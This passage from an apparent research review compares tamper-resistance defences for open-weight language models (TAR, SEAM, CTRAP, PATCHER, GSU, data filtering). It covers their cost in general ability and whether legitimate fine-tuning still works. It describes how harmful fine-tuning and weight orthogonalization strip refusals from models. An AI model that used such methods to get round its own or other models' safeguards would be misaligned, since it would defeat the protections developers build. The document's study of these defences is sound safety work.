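Developers of defences have tended to use their own attacks and measures of ability, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to test defences in the same way. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, several of which already had defences. For almost every pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The researchers then kept the most harmful version of the model that retained at least 90% of its general ability score from before the attack.

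That score comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question and more emphasis on reasoning. TamperBench uses 560 of its questions, so a score near 45% has a sampling error of about four points either way. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by at least a tenth too. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow this pattern, so MMLU-Pro may be a poor guide to what a virology group would lose.

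Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the developers of the defences. The undefended model scored about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, and the refusal version of TAR scored about 0.18. The test asks for a letter, but in 22% of its responses the TAR model wrote out an answer without one, which the undefended model never did. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to this formatting problem. But when they had another language model grade the answers more leniently, the TAR model's score rose only to 0.24, so most of the drop was a real loss of ability.

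TAR did make the model somewhat more resistant: after malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TamperBench also grades harmfulness from 0 to 1, based partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, and TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12. Part of that reduction could come from the loss of general ability, since a less capable model gives less useful harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues found this effect in small undefended models, which looked safer than large ones even though they refused about as often.

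CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts similarly to one another, had the opposite result. The model kept its MMLU-Pro score of about 0.45, but its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. An earlier *TamperBench* abstract described a defence called "Triplet", apparently CRL under another name, as often the most robust and the best at preserving ability. The newer tests support only the claim about ability.

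Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. The worst losses came from two of them:

- CTRL rewrites the training answers in more predictable wording before fine-tuning the model on them.
- T-Vaccine gives the model safety training while disturbing selected layers, to prepare it for the disturbance that harmful fine-tuning causes.

On two Llama models, both defences reduced MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, slightly worse than guessing. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four other defences, including CRL, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models in the comparison.

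### Why developers and outsiders get different figures

For TAR, the two sets of figures mostly come from different versions of the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported MMLU scores for the versions that block dangerous knowledge, while TamperBench tested the version that refuses harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the refusal version only on conversation and left its full effect on abilities to future work. They also retrained the knowledge-blocking models after finding a lot of hazardous material in training data that was supposed to be harmless. Two groups that both report testing TAR may therefore have tested quite different weights.

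The benchmarks also differ, and damage to a model seems to lower its score more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. If guessing scores about 10% on MMLU-Pro, the undefended model scored 35 points above guessing and the TAR model 8 points above, or 14 with lenient grading. The refusal version therefore lost at least 60% of its score above guessing, twice the share that the biosecurity version lost on MMLU. It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from the test and how much from the version.

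A method can apparently do well on its developer's measure and still produce a model that is nearly useless to anyone who does not fine-tune it. The original T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness by fine-tuning the protected model on a harmless task and then testing it on that task. Hossain and colleagues repeated one of those experiments on an older Llama model and got 91.2% accuracy, close to the published 92.4%. But when they applied T-Vaccine to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model without further fine-tuning, it copied example answers out of the prompt, stopped before reaching an answer, or refused harmless questions.

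Outsiders' tests can also make a method look worse than it is. CTRL's designers trained for 50 passes through the data, but Hossain and colleagues cut this to 5 because 50 made the model forget too much. Even then, the model often repeated an answer from one of the examples in its prompt, or just the word "assistant". The same model did just as badly when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same mixture of data without CTRL's rewriting. So the data or the training settings probably caused the collapse, and the protective part of the method may not have contributed.

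A competent developer would notice a model that keeps repeating "assistant" and would not release it. The CTRL and T-Vaccine scores are therefore better evidence that these methods are fragile than that users would face losses this large. TAR's 0.18 deserves more weight because it comes from a model that TAR's developers published.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Some loss is expected, because a model that knows less about dangerous biology will probably know less about neighbouring biology too. But TAR's losses were on subjects the researchers had chosen as unrelated to the blocked one, and there is no obvious reason a biosecurity safeguard should make a model worse at law or history.

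Some results suggest that better methods could avoid much of this loss. RMU, an earlier unlearning method that also scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text, left the Llama model with 65.8% on other subjects, compared with 59.7% for random mapping. It lowered the biosecurity score almost as far, to 31.2% compared with 27.3%. Neither method resists tampering by itself, and RMU's hazardous score returned to 64.9% after attacks. A version of TAR that started from RMU might lose less general ability, if the rest of the training still worked.

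Careful tuning also helps preserve general ability. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect, and for a simplified version of TAR. They selected settings only for reducing harmfulness after a deliberately weak attack, but the new settings also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with the original settings and by 8 with the new ones. Neither method withstood the full-strength attack with the original or the new settings.

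SpecDef leaves general ability almost unchanged, which also shows that a model can resist tampering without a large loss at release. However, legitimate fine-tuners may find its effect on training worse.

Some newer methods limit the loss of general ability from the start. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, or GSU. It relies on small units inside the model, called gates, whose output barely changes when their input is strongly negative, so almost no training signal passes through them in that state. GSU first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text to find the gates that the training activates most. It then trains the original model so that forbidden text gives those gates strongly negative inputs.

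Li and colleagues adjusted every method in their main comparison until it kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness. The same rule would allow TAR to lose at most about 3.4 points from its starting score of 67.3%.

Li and colleagues' results do not show that GSU matches TAR's resistance with a third of the loss in general ability, because their test was probably much easier to withstand than most of the attacks in the TAR paper. After 125 steps of retraining on biological hazards, Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP with GSU, 35.2% with TAR and 65.4% without protection. But plain RMU, which had failed against the attacks in the TAR paper, scored 34.8% in the same test. Li and colleagues also used a different model, fewer steps and a much lower learning rate than most of those attacks.

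GSU's other results vary a lot. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used GSU to try to stop models from learning facts about 20 invented authors. They measured how much of each answer a model could reproduce from memory after five passes through the attacker's data. GSU reduced the score from 16.3 to 12.4 for the smallest Llama model, but for Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, the score was slightly higher with GSU (92.9) than without it (90.9). The Qwen score fell to 45.1 when GSU used exactly the same data as the attacker, but a real developer would rarely have that data.

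So the size of TAR's loss probably reflects TAR's own design more than tamper resistance in general. No method has yet been shown to keep the loss small, leave the model trainable and withstand strong attacks by outsiders. The low-loss methods in TamperBench offered almost no protection from malicious attacks, and GSU has not been tested against attacks as strong as those.

### What hardening costs the developer

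Rehearsing attacks also takes computing power. TAR simulates 64 attack steps for every update of the real model, so 750 updates require 48,000 steps, nearly 100 times as many as a 500-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 processors for a model with only 8 billion parameters. They still had to move part of the training software's data to ordinary memory to make room, and they list the resources needed to scale up to larger models as a limitation.

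When the researchers varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, models trained against longer ones resisted a real attack for longer. Longer simulations also require more computing, so a developer who wants more resistance should expect to pay more.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that reduces computation by reusing simulated attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records how far each weight moved. It then trains the real model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that shift added to its weights, before simulating a new attack. Fifteen cycles take 4,500 attack steps, whereas simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would have taken 4.5 million.

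The paper, whose main experiments use a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compares the costs of several defences with those of ordinary safety training:

| Method | Time (hours) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| PATCHER, attack and defence in parallel | 1.55 | 91 |

PATCHER also gave better protection than TAR in this comparison. After an attack that mixed harmful examples with school mathematics, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to 18% of the prompts in one test set, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training and 91% for TAR. It is unclear whether PATCHER preserves general ability, because the main experiments measure usefulness by the model's mathematics score after fine-tuning, the same kind of test that concealed T-Vaccine's losses. The paper also reports that training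 only on the shifted weights gave the most resistance but could leave the model incoherent, so PATCHER seems to involve a trade-off much like TAR's.

A company that can afford to train a large model can probably tolerate doubling the cost of one late stage of safety training. The lost ability may cost it more. Li and colleagues point out that even modest improvements in performance often take considerable training time and computing power, and a safeguard like TAR reverses some of that improvement.

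## Can a hardened model still be fine-tuned for ordinary work?

Several teams have fine-tuned their own hardened models on harmless data, and most report that the models learn about as well as unprotected ones. But the training runs were short, many of the tasks were easy, and hardly any of the data was closely related to the subjects the safeguards block.

### TAR and economics

Tamirisa and colleagues trained two of their TAR models on economics texts. They made two passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the rate they used in one of their biosecurity attacks. They then tested the models on high-school economics questions and on the hazardous questions from WMDP.

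| Blocked subject | Economics questions: before → after | Hazardous questions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
| Chemistry | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

Both models learned some economics and stayed close to guessing (25%) on the hazardous questions. However, Tamirisa and colleagues report no results for an undefended model trained on the same texts, so the experiment can't show how much the safeguard reduced performance in economics. The biosecurity version of TAR had lost an average of 12.6 points across subjects unrelated to biosecurity. If its economics score fell by about as much, the original Llama model would have scored roughly 72% before training on any of the texts. In that case, the five-point gain might be partly recovered ability, and an economist would still do better with the original.

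The low hazardous scores also show only that training on economics texts didn't restore the blocked knowledge. They don't show whether the retrained models would still resist an attacker, because harmless training can make later harmful training more effective. When TAR's simulated attacks didn't include harmless training followed by harmful training, models trained on harmless text and then on biosecurity text scored 58.7% on the hazardous questions. Including that sequence lowered the score to 29.7%.

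### RepNoise and the trainability condition

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, ran a better-controlled test. Their method, RepNoise, is now mainly of historical interest, but several of them had also written the immunization paper, and they tested its trainability condition directly. RepNoise minimises

L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful

L_harmless is the usual loss on harmless text. L_noise is small when the model's internal activations on harmful text look like random noise. The minus sign before L_harmful means training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

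The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without RepNoise, for one pass through each of five datasets that involve structured data and text. They scored the output by its word overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored between 0.06 and 0.23 before training and between 0.25 and 0.83 afterward. The RepNoise model's final scores were within 0.01 of the original model's on all five datasets.

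The choice of tasks follows the immunization paper's advice, but the test compares the models at only one point in training. Two models that perform equally well after a full pass through the training data may have learned at different speeds, and a fine-tuner with only a few hundred examples might notice slower learning that this test would not detect.

The researchers then attacked the fine-tuned models with 1,000 harmful examples. Without prior harmless training, the attack had raised the RepNoise model's harmfulness score to 0.08. After harmless training on CACAPO, one of the five datasets, the same attack raised the score to 0.27. After training on each of the other four, the score was at most 0.08. Rosati and colleagues suggest that more harmless fine-tuning could undo the defence. They also found that higher learning rates, more data, or harmful questions from another dataset could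 defeat it. The results therefore show that a hardened model can be easy to fine-tune, but they don't show that this is possible for a strongly protected model.

### How a self-destructing model works

RepNoise is meant to make harmful training ineffective. A self-destructing model instead loses its general ability when an attacker trains it for harmful use.

Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, using BERT-style models, an older type of language model. They simulated harmful fine-tuning and searched for starting weights from which harmful tasks would be hard to learn but harmless ones would not. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) describe TAR as an improved version of that method for large language models. They say the earlier models remained vulnerable to high learning rates and large harmful datasets because nothing linked learning harmful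 tasks to the ability to do harmless ones.

Their own method, SEAM, makes that connection explicit. It uses two gradients, each of which points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. One, g_harm, comes from harmful questions with harmful answers. The other, g_general, comes from ordinary instructions and answers. SEAM's trap is the cosine of the angle between them:

L_trap = cos(g_harm, g_general)

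The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Minimising L_trap pushes them towards being opposed. If an attacker then takes one small training step with learning rate η, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

−η × ‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_general‖ × cos(g_harm, g_general)

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. When the cosine is negative, the whole expression is positive, so a step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

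The full loss has two more parts:

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × L_trap

L_unlearn makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful questions. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01 and trained for 500 steps. Without L_refuse, the model scored close to chance on general benchmarks before any attack. Without L_trap, attacks left its general ability mostly intact.

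To test the complete method, the researchers trained a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, its average score on four general benchmarks fell from about 51% to about 26%, and it answered questions with strings of disconnected common words. Retraining the damaged model with fifty passes through 10,000 examples, whether harmless, harmful or mixed, brought the score no higher than 25.8%.

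### What SEAM and CTRAP cost on harmless tasks

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B and the SEAM version on harmless tasks:

| Harmless task | Original | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST2) | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics and logic questions | 44.7% | 43.3% |
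| Medical questions | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Law and politics questions | 52.8% | 53.5% |

SEAM's only losses of more than a point are on the two mathematical tasks. These losses may be due to chance, but BECON, the plateau-based method, also lost about two points on school mathematics and almost nothing on film reviews. Classifying film reviews is so easy that fine-tuning can probably restore the skill even in a damaged model. T-Vaccine scored well after fine-tuning despite being badly damaged at release, so a good result on SST2 or AGNEWS is weak evidence, and results on mathematics are more informative.

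Testing on Llama-2-7B also favours SEAM. Before any fine-tuning, SEAM lowered that model's score on the four general benchmarks by less than one point, but it lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.3 points, from 61.5% to 55.2%. Someone fine-tuning the Llama 3 model would start further below the original model's performance, and the harmless fine-tuning scores for Llama-2-7B don't show how much of that gap training would close.

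Wang and colleagues compare SEAM's harmless fine-tuning only with the undefended model. A comparison between defences comes from Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*. CTRAP is also a trap, but it makes the collapse itself the training target. It minimises

L_alignment(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α × g_harm)

L_alignment is the loss on ordinary safety and helpfulness examples. The expression θ − α × g_harm gives the weights after one simulated step of harmful training, and L_collapse is low when a model with those weights predicts the same fixed word whatever the input. An attacked CTRAP model ends up repeating "error". Chen and colleagues presented a related method, SDD, in 2025. Wang and colleagues describe SDD as making high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning.

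Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA on 500 harmless examples per task. With 20 passes and 10 examples per step, that comes to 1,000 steps. The table below gives average accuracy over the three models. The last column gives the share of responses from one of them, Gemma2-9B, that were harmful after separate training on 500 harmful examples.

| Safeguard | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics | Harmful responses after attack |
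|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 93.0% | 85.6% | 40.7% | 65.5% |
| Vaccine | 90.6% | 85.5% | 36.1% | 58.0% |
| Booster | 92.9% | 85.6% | 43.7% | 66.9% |
| RepNoise | 91.6% | 85.9% | 41.1% | 62.6% |
| NPO | 92.5% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 61.0% |
| CTRAP | 93.7% | 84.9% | 40.7% | 11.3% |

Vaccine, the method that T-Vaccine adapted, was the only safeguard that clearly hurt harmless fine-tuning, lowering the mathematics score by 4.6 points. Booster, RepNoise and NPO (an unlearning method that trains a model away from harmful answers) did not clearly hurt it, but they did little to stop the attacker. CTRAP was the only safeguard in the table that gave strong protection and still let the model learn harmless tasks normally.

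That result is encouraging, but it was less consistent across models than the averages suggest. In mathematics, CTRAP finished 3.0 points below ordinary safety training on Qwen2-7B and 3.1 points above it on Gemma2-9B. With 1,000 test questions per model, differences of that size could easily be noise. Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned at a learning rate of only 0.00001, though they used a rate 50 times higher to install the safeguard. A legitimate fine-tuner who prefers faster training would be outside the range they tested.

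We also can't rank SEAM against CTRAP by combining the two papers' results, because their baselines differ. The unprotected Llama-2-7B scored 18.8% in mathematics in SEAM's tests, while the model with ordinary safety training scored 10.9% in CTRAP's.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes a longer test of PATCHER, which rehearses attacks without setting a trap. The test fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 800 mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples. The paper reports that PATCHER preserved mathematics accuracy compared with ordinary safety training. The PATCHER model could therefore still learn a harmless task from data that was one-fifth harmful, a mix in which a trap might interfere with learning.

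### Could harmless data trigger the trap?

Fine-tuning can damage a self-destructing model whether or not the user means harm. The first-order effect of each step on general ability depends on cos(g_user, g_general), where g_user is the gradient from the user's data and g_general is the gradient from general tasks. SEAM trains the model so that these gradients oppose each other when the data is harmful. Its developers took their harmful examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories, including animal abuse and violent crime. Nobody knows exactly how much other text would also damage the model's general ability.

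The trap extends beyond the examples used to build it. Wang and colleagues built one version of SEAM from seven BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the model's general score still fell from 50.9% to 33.7%. In another experiment, adding random noise to the attacker's gradients made little difference, which suggests that the trap does not need a close match. Both properties are useful in a safeguard, but they also make it more plausible that legitimate fine-tuning could trigger the trap by accident.

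Tamirisa and colleagues warn of a similar problem with TAR. When TAR keeps hazardous knowledge from returning, the attacked model also does badly on harmless subjects. They say that legitimate fine-tuners must therefore keep material like the blocked texts out of their data or risk a poor model. Such material is easy to miss. Tamirisa's team at first overlooked it in their own training data, and a hospital department is unlikely to check its data more carefully than they did. The virology group might not be able to remove the material without defeating the purpose of the training.

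The risk probably depends on what the model has to learn to write, as well as the subject:

- **Content moderation.** A typical training set pairs abusive comments with labels such as "threat". If the software calculates the loss only on the labels, the model never practises writing abuse, and its gradient may look quite unlike g_harm. Training it to predict the comments themselves would be riskier.
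- **Toxicology.** A model trained on papers about lethal doses learns to produce that text. SEAM and CTRAP might still ignore it, because their harmful examples are conversations in which the model helps someone do wrong. TAR seems more likely to react, since its knowledge-blocking versions target hazardous text.
- **Security code.** Defenders often train on a flaw together with its fix, and sometimes on a working exploit. The exploit could be the same code an attacker would use.

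These predictions are based on how the methods work, and experiments could easily prove them wrong. In the closest published test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SEAM on "sensitive yet benign" prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions that models often refuse. Even a perfect result would not settle the cases above, because alarming questions with innocent answers are milder training data than toxicology papers or working exploits. Yi and colleagues found that purely harmless data did not trigger CTRAP, but a mixture of harmless and harmful data gradually did.

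LoRA should offer some protection against collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on 10,000 harmful examples with LoRA, its general score ended at about 48%, down from 50.8% at release. Applying LoRA to more of the model's matrices lowered it to about 44–45%. The outright collapses came from full fine-tuning. A low learning rate helps only for a while. At 0.000001, full fine-tuning on harmful data left the score at 45.5% after 2,500 steps and 25.7% after 50,000.

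A legitimate fine-tuner who triggers the trap can download the model again, and so loses only the time and computing power spent on the failed run. That may still be a serious nuisance if the failure looks like an ordinary bug. The software gives no warning, and the obvious responses, such as training longer or raising the learning rate, could make the collapse worse.

An attacker may be able to avoid triggering SEAM by using a method that needs no harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tried weight orthogonalization, which edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. It succeeded on 98% of prompts with the SEAM model, compared with 99% with the original. Additional training on more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36%. Without similar training, a novice with a ready-made script could get past the safeguard, while a toxicologist fine-tuning the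 model for legitimate work might still trigger it.

### An experiment that would settle it

Testing for accidental triggering would not require a new method or unusually large computers:

1. Start with one open-weight model and make versions of it hardened with SEAM, CTRAP and TAR.
2. Collect pairs of harmless datasets that match in size, format and difficulty but differ in how close they are to the blocked material. Toxicology papers could go with cardiology papers, comments labelled for abuse with comments labelled for topic, and security fixes with ordinary bug fixes.
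3. Fine-tune every version, including the original, on every dataset. Use both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with several learning rates.
4. Measure the new skill and unrelated abilities every hundred steps or so, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.

If a hardened model loses unrelated abilities when fine-tuned on toxicology data but not on cardiology data, and the original model keeps them in both cases, the toxicology data has probably triggered the trap. Frequent measurements during training would also reveal any delay in learning, which existing tests mostly miss. Further runs could gradually increase the share of toxicology in a cardiology dataset to show how much a fine-tuner can safely include.

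Before training a SEAM model, a fine-tuner could do a rough check by calculating g_user and g_general on a few batches of data and seeing whether their cosine is negative. A positive cosine would be reassuring but no guarantee, because the angle can change during training.

### Types of fine-tuning that remain untested

The CTRAP tests of harmless fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps, and the PATCHER test, which included some harmful data, ran for 2,000. A company that continues training a model on its whole archive might need far more. In the SEAM experiment at the lowest learning rate, damage took tens of thousands of steps to appear, though that experiment used only harmful data. In a mostly harmless archive, the effect of a few harmful documents might build up, or the rest of the data might cancel it out.

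These experiments all use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for good results, such as code that passes its tests, so the model learns in large part from its own attempts. Token Buncher, a defence by Feng and colleagues, is designed to make a model self-destruct under harmful reinforcement learning. A fair test of how it affects legitimate fine-tuners would compare harmless reinforcement learning on the protected and original models. The same comparison would be useful for SEAM and CTRAP.

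None of the tests was designed to measure how well a hardened model learns another language. The broadcaster working in te reo Māori has to teach a model vocabulary and grammar it has barely seen, which probably requires larger changes to the weights than training it to sort English news stories. If a safeguard interferes more the more the weights change, speakers of small languages could be affected first.

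The harmless fine-tuning results above also all come from small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b is about 13 times that size. Wang and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from testing SEAM on very large models. Larger models might have more capacity to keep harmful and harmless learning separate, but the Llama results are a reason not to assume so, because SEAM damaged the newer 8-billion-parameter model more than the older 7-billion-parameter one.

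## What do researchers lose when dangerous knowledge is left out of a model?

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef all change a model after its main training. Data filtering happens before that training, when the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the data so that the model never learns it. Nothing in the weights resists further training, so a filtered model should be as easy for the legal department to train on contracts as an ordinary one. The virology group's model also learns normally, but it starts out knowing much less about viruses.

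### How Deep Ignorance filters training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that lack the kind of biology covered by WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that TAR's developers also used. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. A keyword screen checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model drew up from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
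2. A small classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest. It gives each passage a probability of being hazardous, and the pipeline discards the whole document if any passage exceeds a threshold.
3. The developer trains a new model from scratch on what is left.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion came from a separate mixture with far more scientific papers. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, so it adds very little to the cost for a company that is about to train a new model anyway. But a developer can't filter a model that already exists, and training a new one is expensive. Each model in the study took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and the compute contract for all the training runs came to $476,000.

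The researchers compared stricter and looser filters. Their "strong filter" discards every document with at least two listed terms, without consulting the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. Their "weak filter" adds the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase to 4.96%.

### Thirty-five million documents

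The main phase drew on about 410 million documents, and the strong filter removed roughly 35 million of them. Most of those were probably harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier on the same data with a threshold of 50%, the pipeline removed 0.94% of documents. By that standard, about eight in nine keyword matches were more likely harmless than hazardous. The weak filter's threshold was about 1%, so it could discard a document even when the classifier was nearly certain that the text was safe.

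Many of the errors come from the keyword list. A published sample of 100 terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "bioinformatics" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug. The researchers kept a term if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled collection were in hazardous papers, so up to 60% could be in general biology papers.

They also published random examples of what the weak filter discarded. Some of the mistakes matter little, such as an article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a report on oil prices, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. But medical researchers also lose material with no obvious connection to weapons, including a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and advice on making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. The great majority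 of the documents removed in the final phase came from a collection of scientific papers.

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that it is hard to tell in advance which classifier will work, though O'Brien and colleagues may be right that better classification is a tractable engineering problem. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents scored 0.96 out of 1. When they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions, the opposite of what they wanted.

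The filter Chen and colleagues chose lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its score above guessing. It had no significant loss on harmless tests. But when they made their filters too aggressive, the main damage was to the model's performance in harmless chemistry and biology.

### The same score measures protection and loss

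O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on two versions of WMDP. One is ordinary multiple choice, without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other is harder because the model never sees the four options together.

| Filter | Hazardous biology: multiple choice | Hazardous biology: options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
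| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points, or about 9% of its score above guessing. TAR's biosecurity version lowered the same measure by about 30%, though on a different model. The weak filter caused almost no loss. Its higher average comes mostly from a single reading test and could easily be chance.

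The researchers also tested high-school and college biology separately, as knowledge the model should keep. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. This is reasonable for testing a safeguard, but it means these biology scores don't cover the virology group's own subject.

The best measure of the group's loss is therefore the WMDP score. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP's questions as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. One asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and anyone developing a gene therapy would want a model to answer it correctly. The drop from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing, measures both how well the safeguard works and how much these researchers lose.

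In return, the developer gets unusually strong protection. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text and report that the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge either.

The filtered models also seem to have kept most of their ability to learn from further training. After the researchers trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both scored about 62% on the reading test. Their MMLU scores fell slightly, by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 3.2 for the filtered one.

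### Unlearning does a different kind of damage

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains small add-ons to a finished model. The add-ons make the model's internal activations on hazardous text unlike the original ones and largely preserve its activations on harmless text. Before any attack, circuit breaking damaged general ability about as little as filtering did. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text.

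For a virologist, the two methods differ most when the prompt includes a paper. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the abstract of a real paper. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did badly even though the abstract contained the answer. The virology group could therefore recover some of a filtered model's missing knowledge by adding its own papers to the prompt, without any training.

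That is probably the worse failure for someone who works close to the blocked subject, since it affects the model's use of text it is given as well as its recall of training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for stronger protection, but doing so would take away the researchers' easiest remedy.

However, researchers can restore unlearned knowledge more easily than they can teach a filtered model the subject for the first time. Unlearning can also damage performance on unrelated subjects, as TAR's losses show. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare filtering and circuit breaking on harmless virology, so it is hard to say which does less harm to nearby subjects overall.

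### Protein models without viruses

Specialised biological models show more precisely who loses what. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from proteins much as a text model learns from sentences. During training, the model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up each protein. A vaccine group could use such a model to predict how a mutation will change a viral protein.

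The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, and the training data came from a set of about 49.5 million protein sequences. The broadest of the four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, or 0.11%. The researchers then tested how well each model could fill in hidden amino acids, rank the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds, even though they are far apart in the sequence.

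In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the mutation score by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of laboratory measurements of viral proteins. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 would mean perfect agreement with the laboratory rankings. Scores on non-viral proteins hardly changed. Accuracy at predicting contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and rose by 0.6 for non-viral ones.

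The filter also separated viral from non-viral performance better in larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral mutation score by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the gain was 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it, so someone who studies human enzymes would lose almost nothing.

Within virology, the losses were uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline at filling in amino acids. Mutation prediction scores fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, one of the more obvious pandemic threats. The filter therefore hurt HIV research badly, and most of the damage overall was to human viruses not on biosecurity control lists. Maiwald and colleagues think retroviruses were hit hardest partly because the unfiltered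 model was best at them, so its scores there had further to fall.

A narrower filter could leave many of these researchers unaffected. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only some virus families from the training data mainly affected performance on those families. A developer who can name the viruses that cause concern may not need to remove the rest.

### What it would take to put the knowledge back

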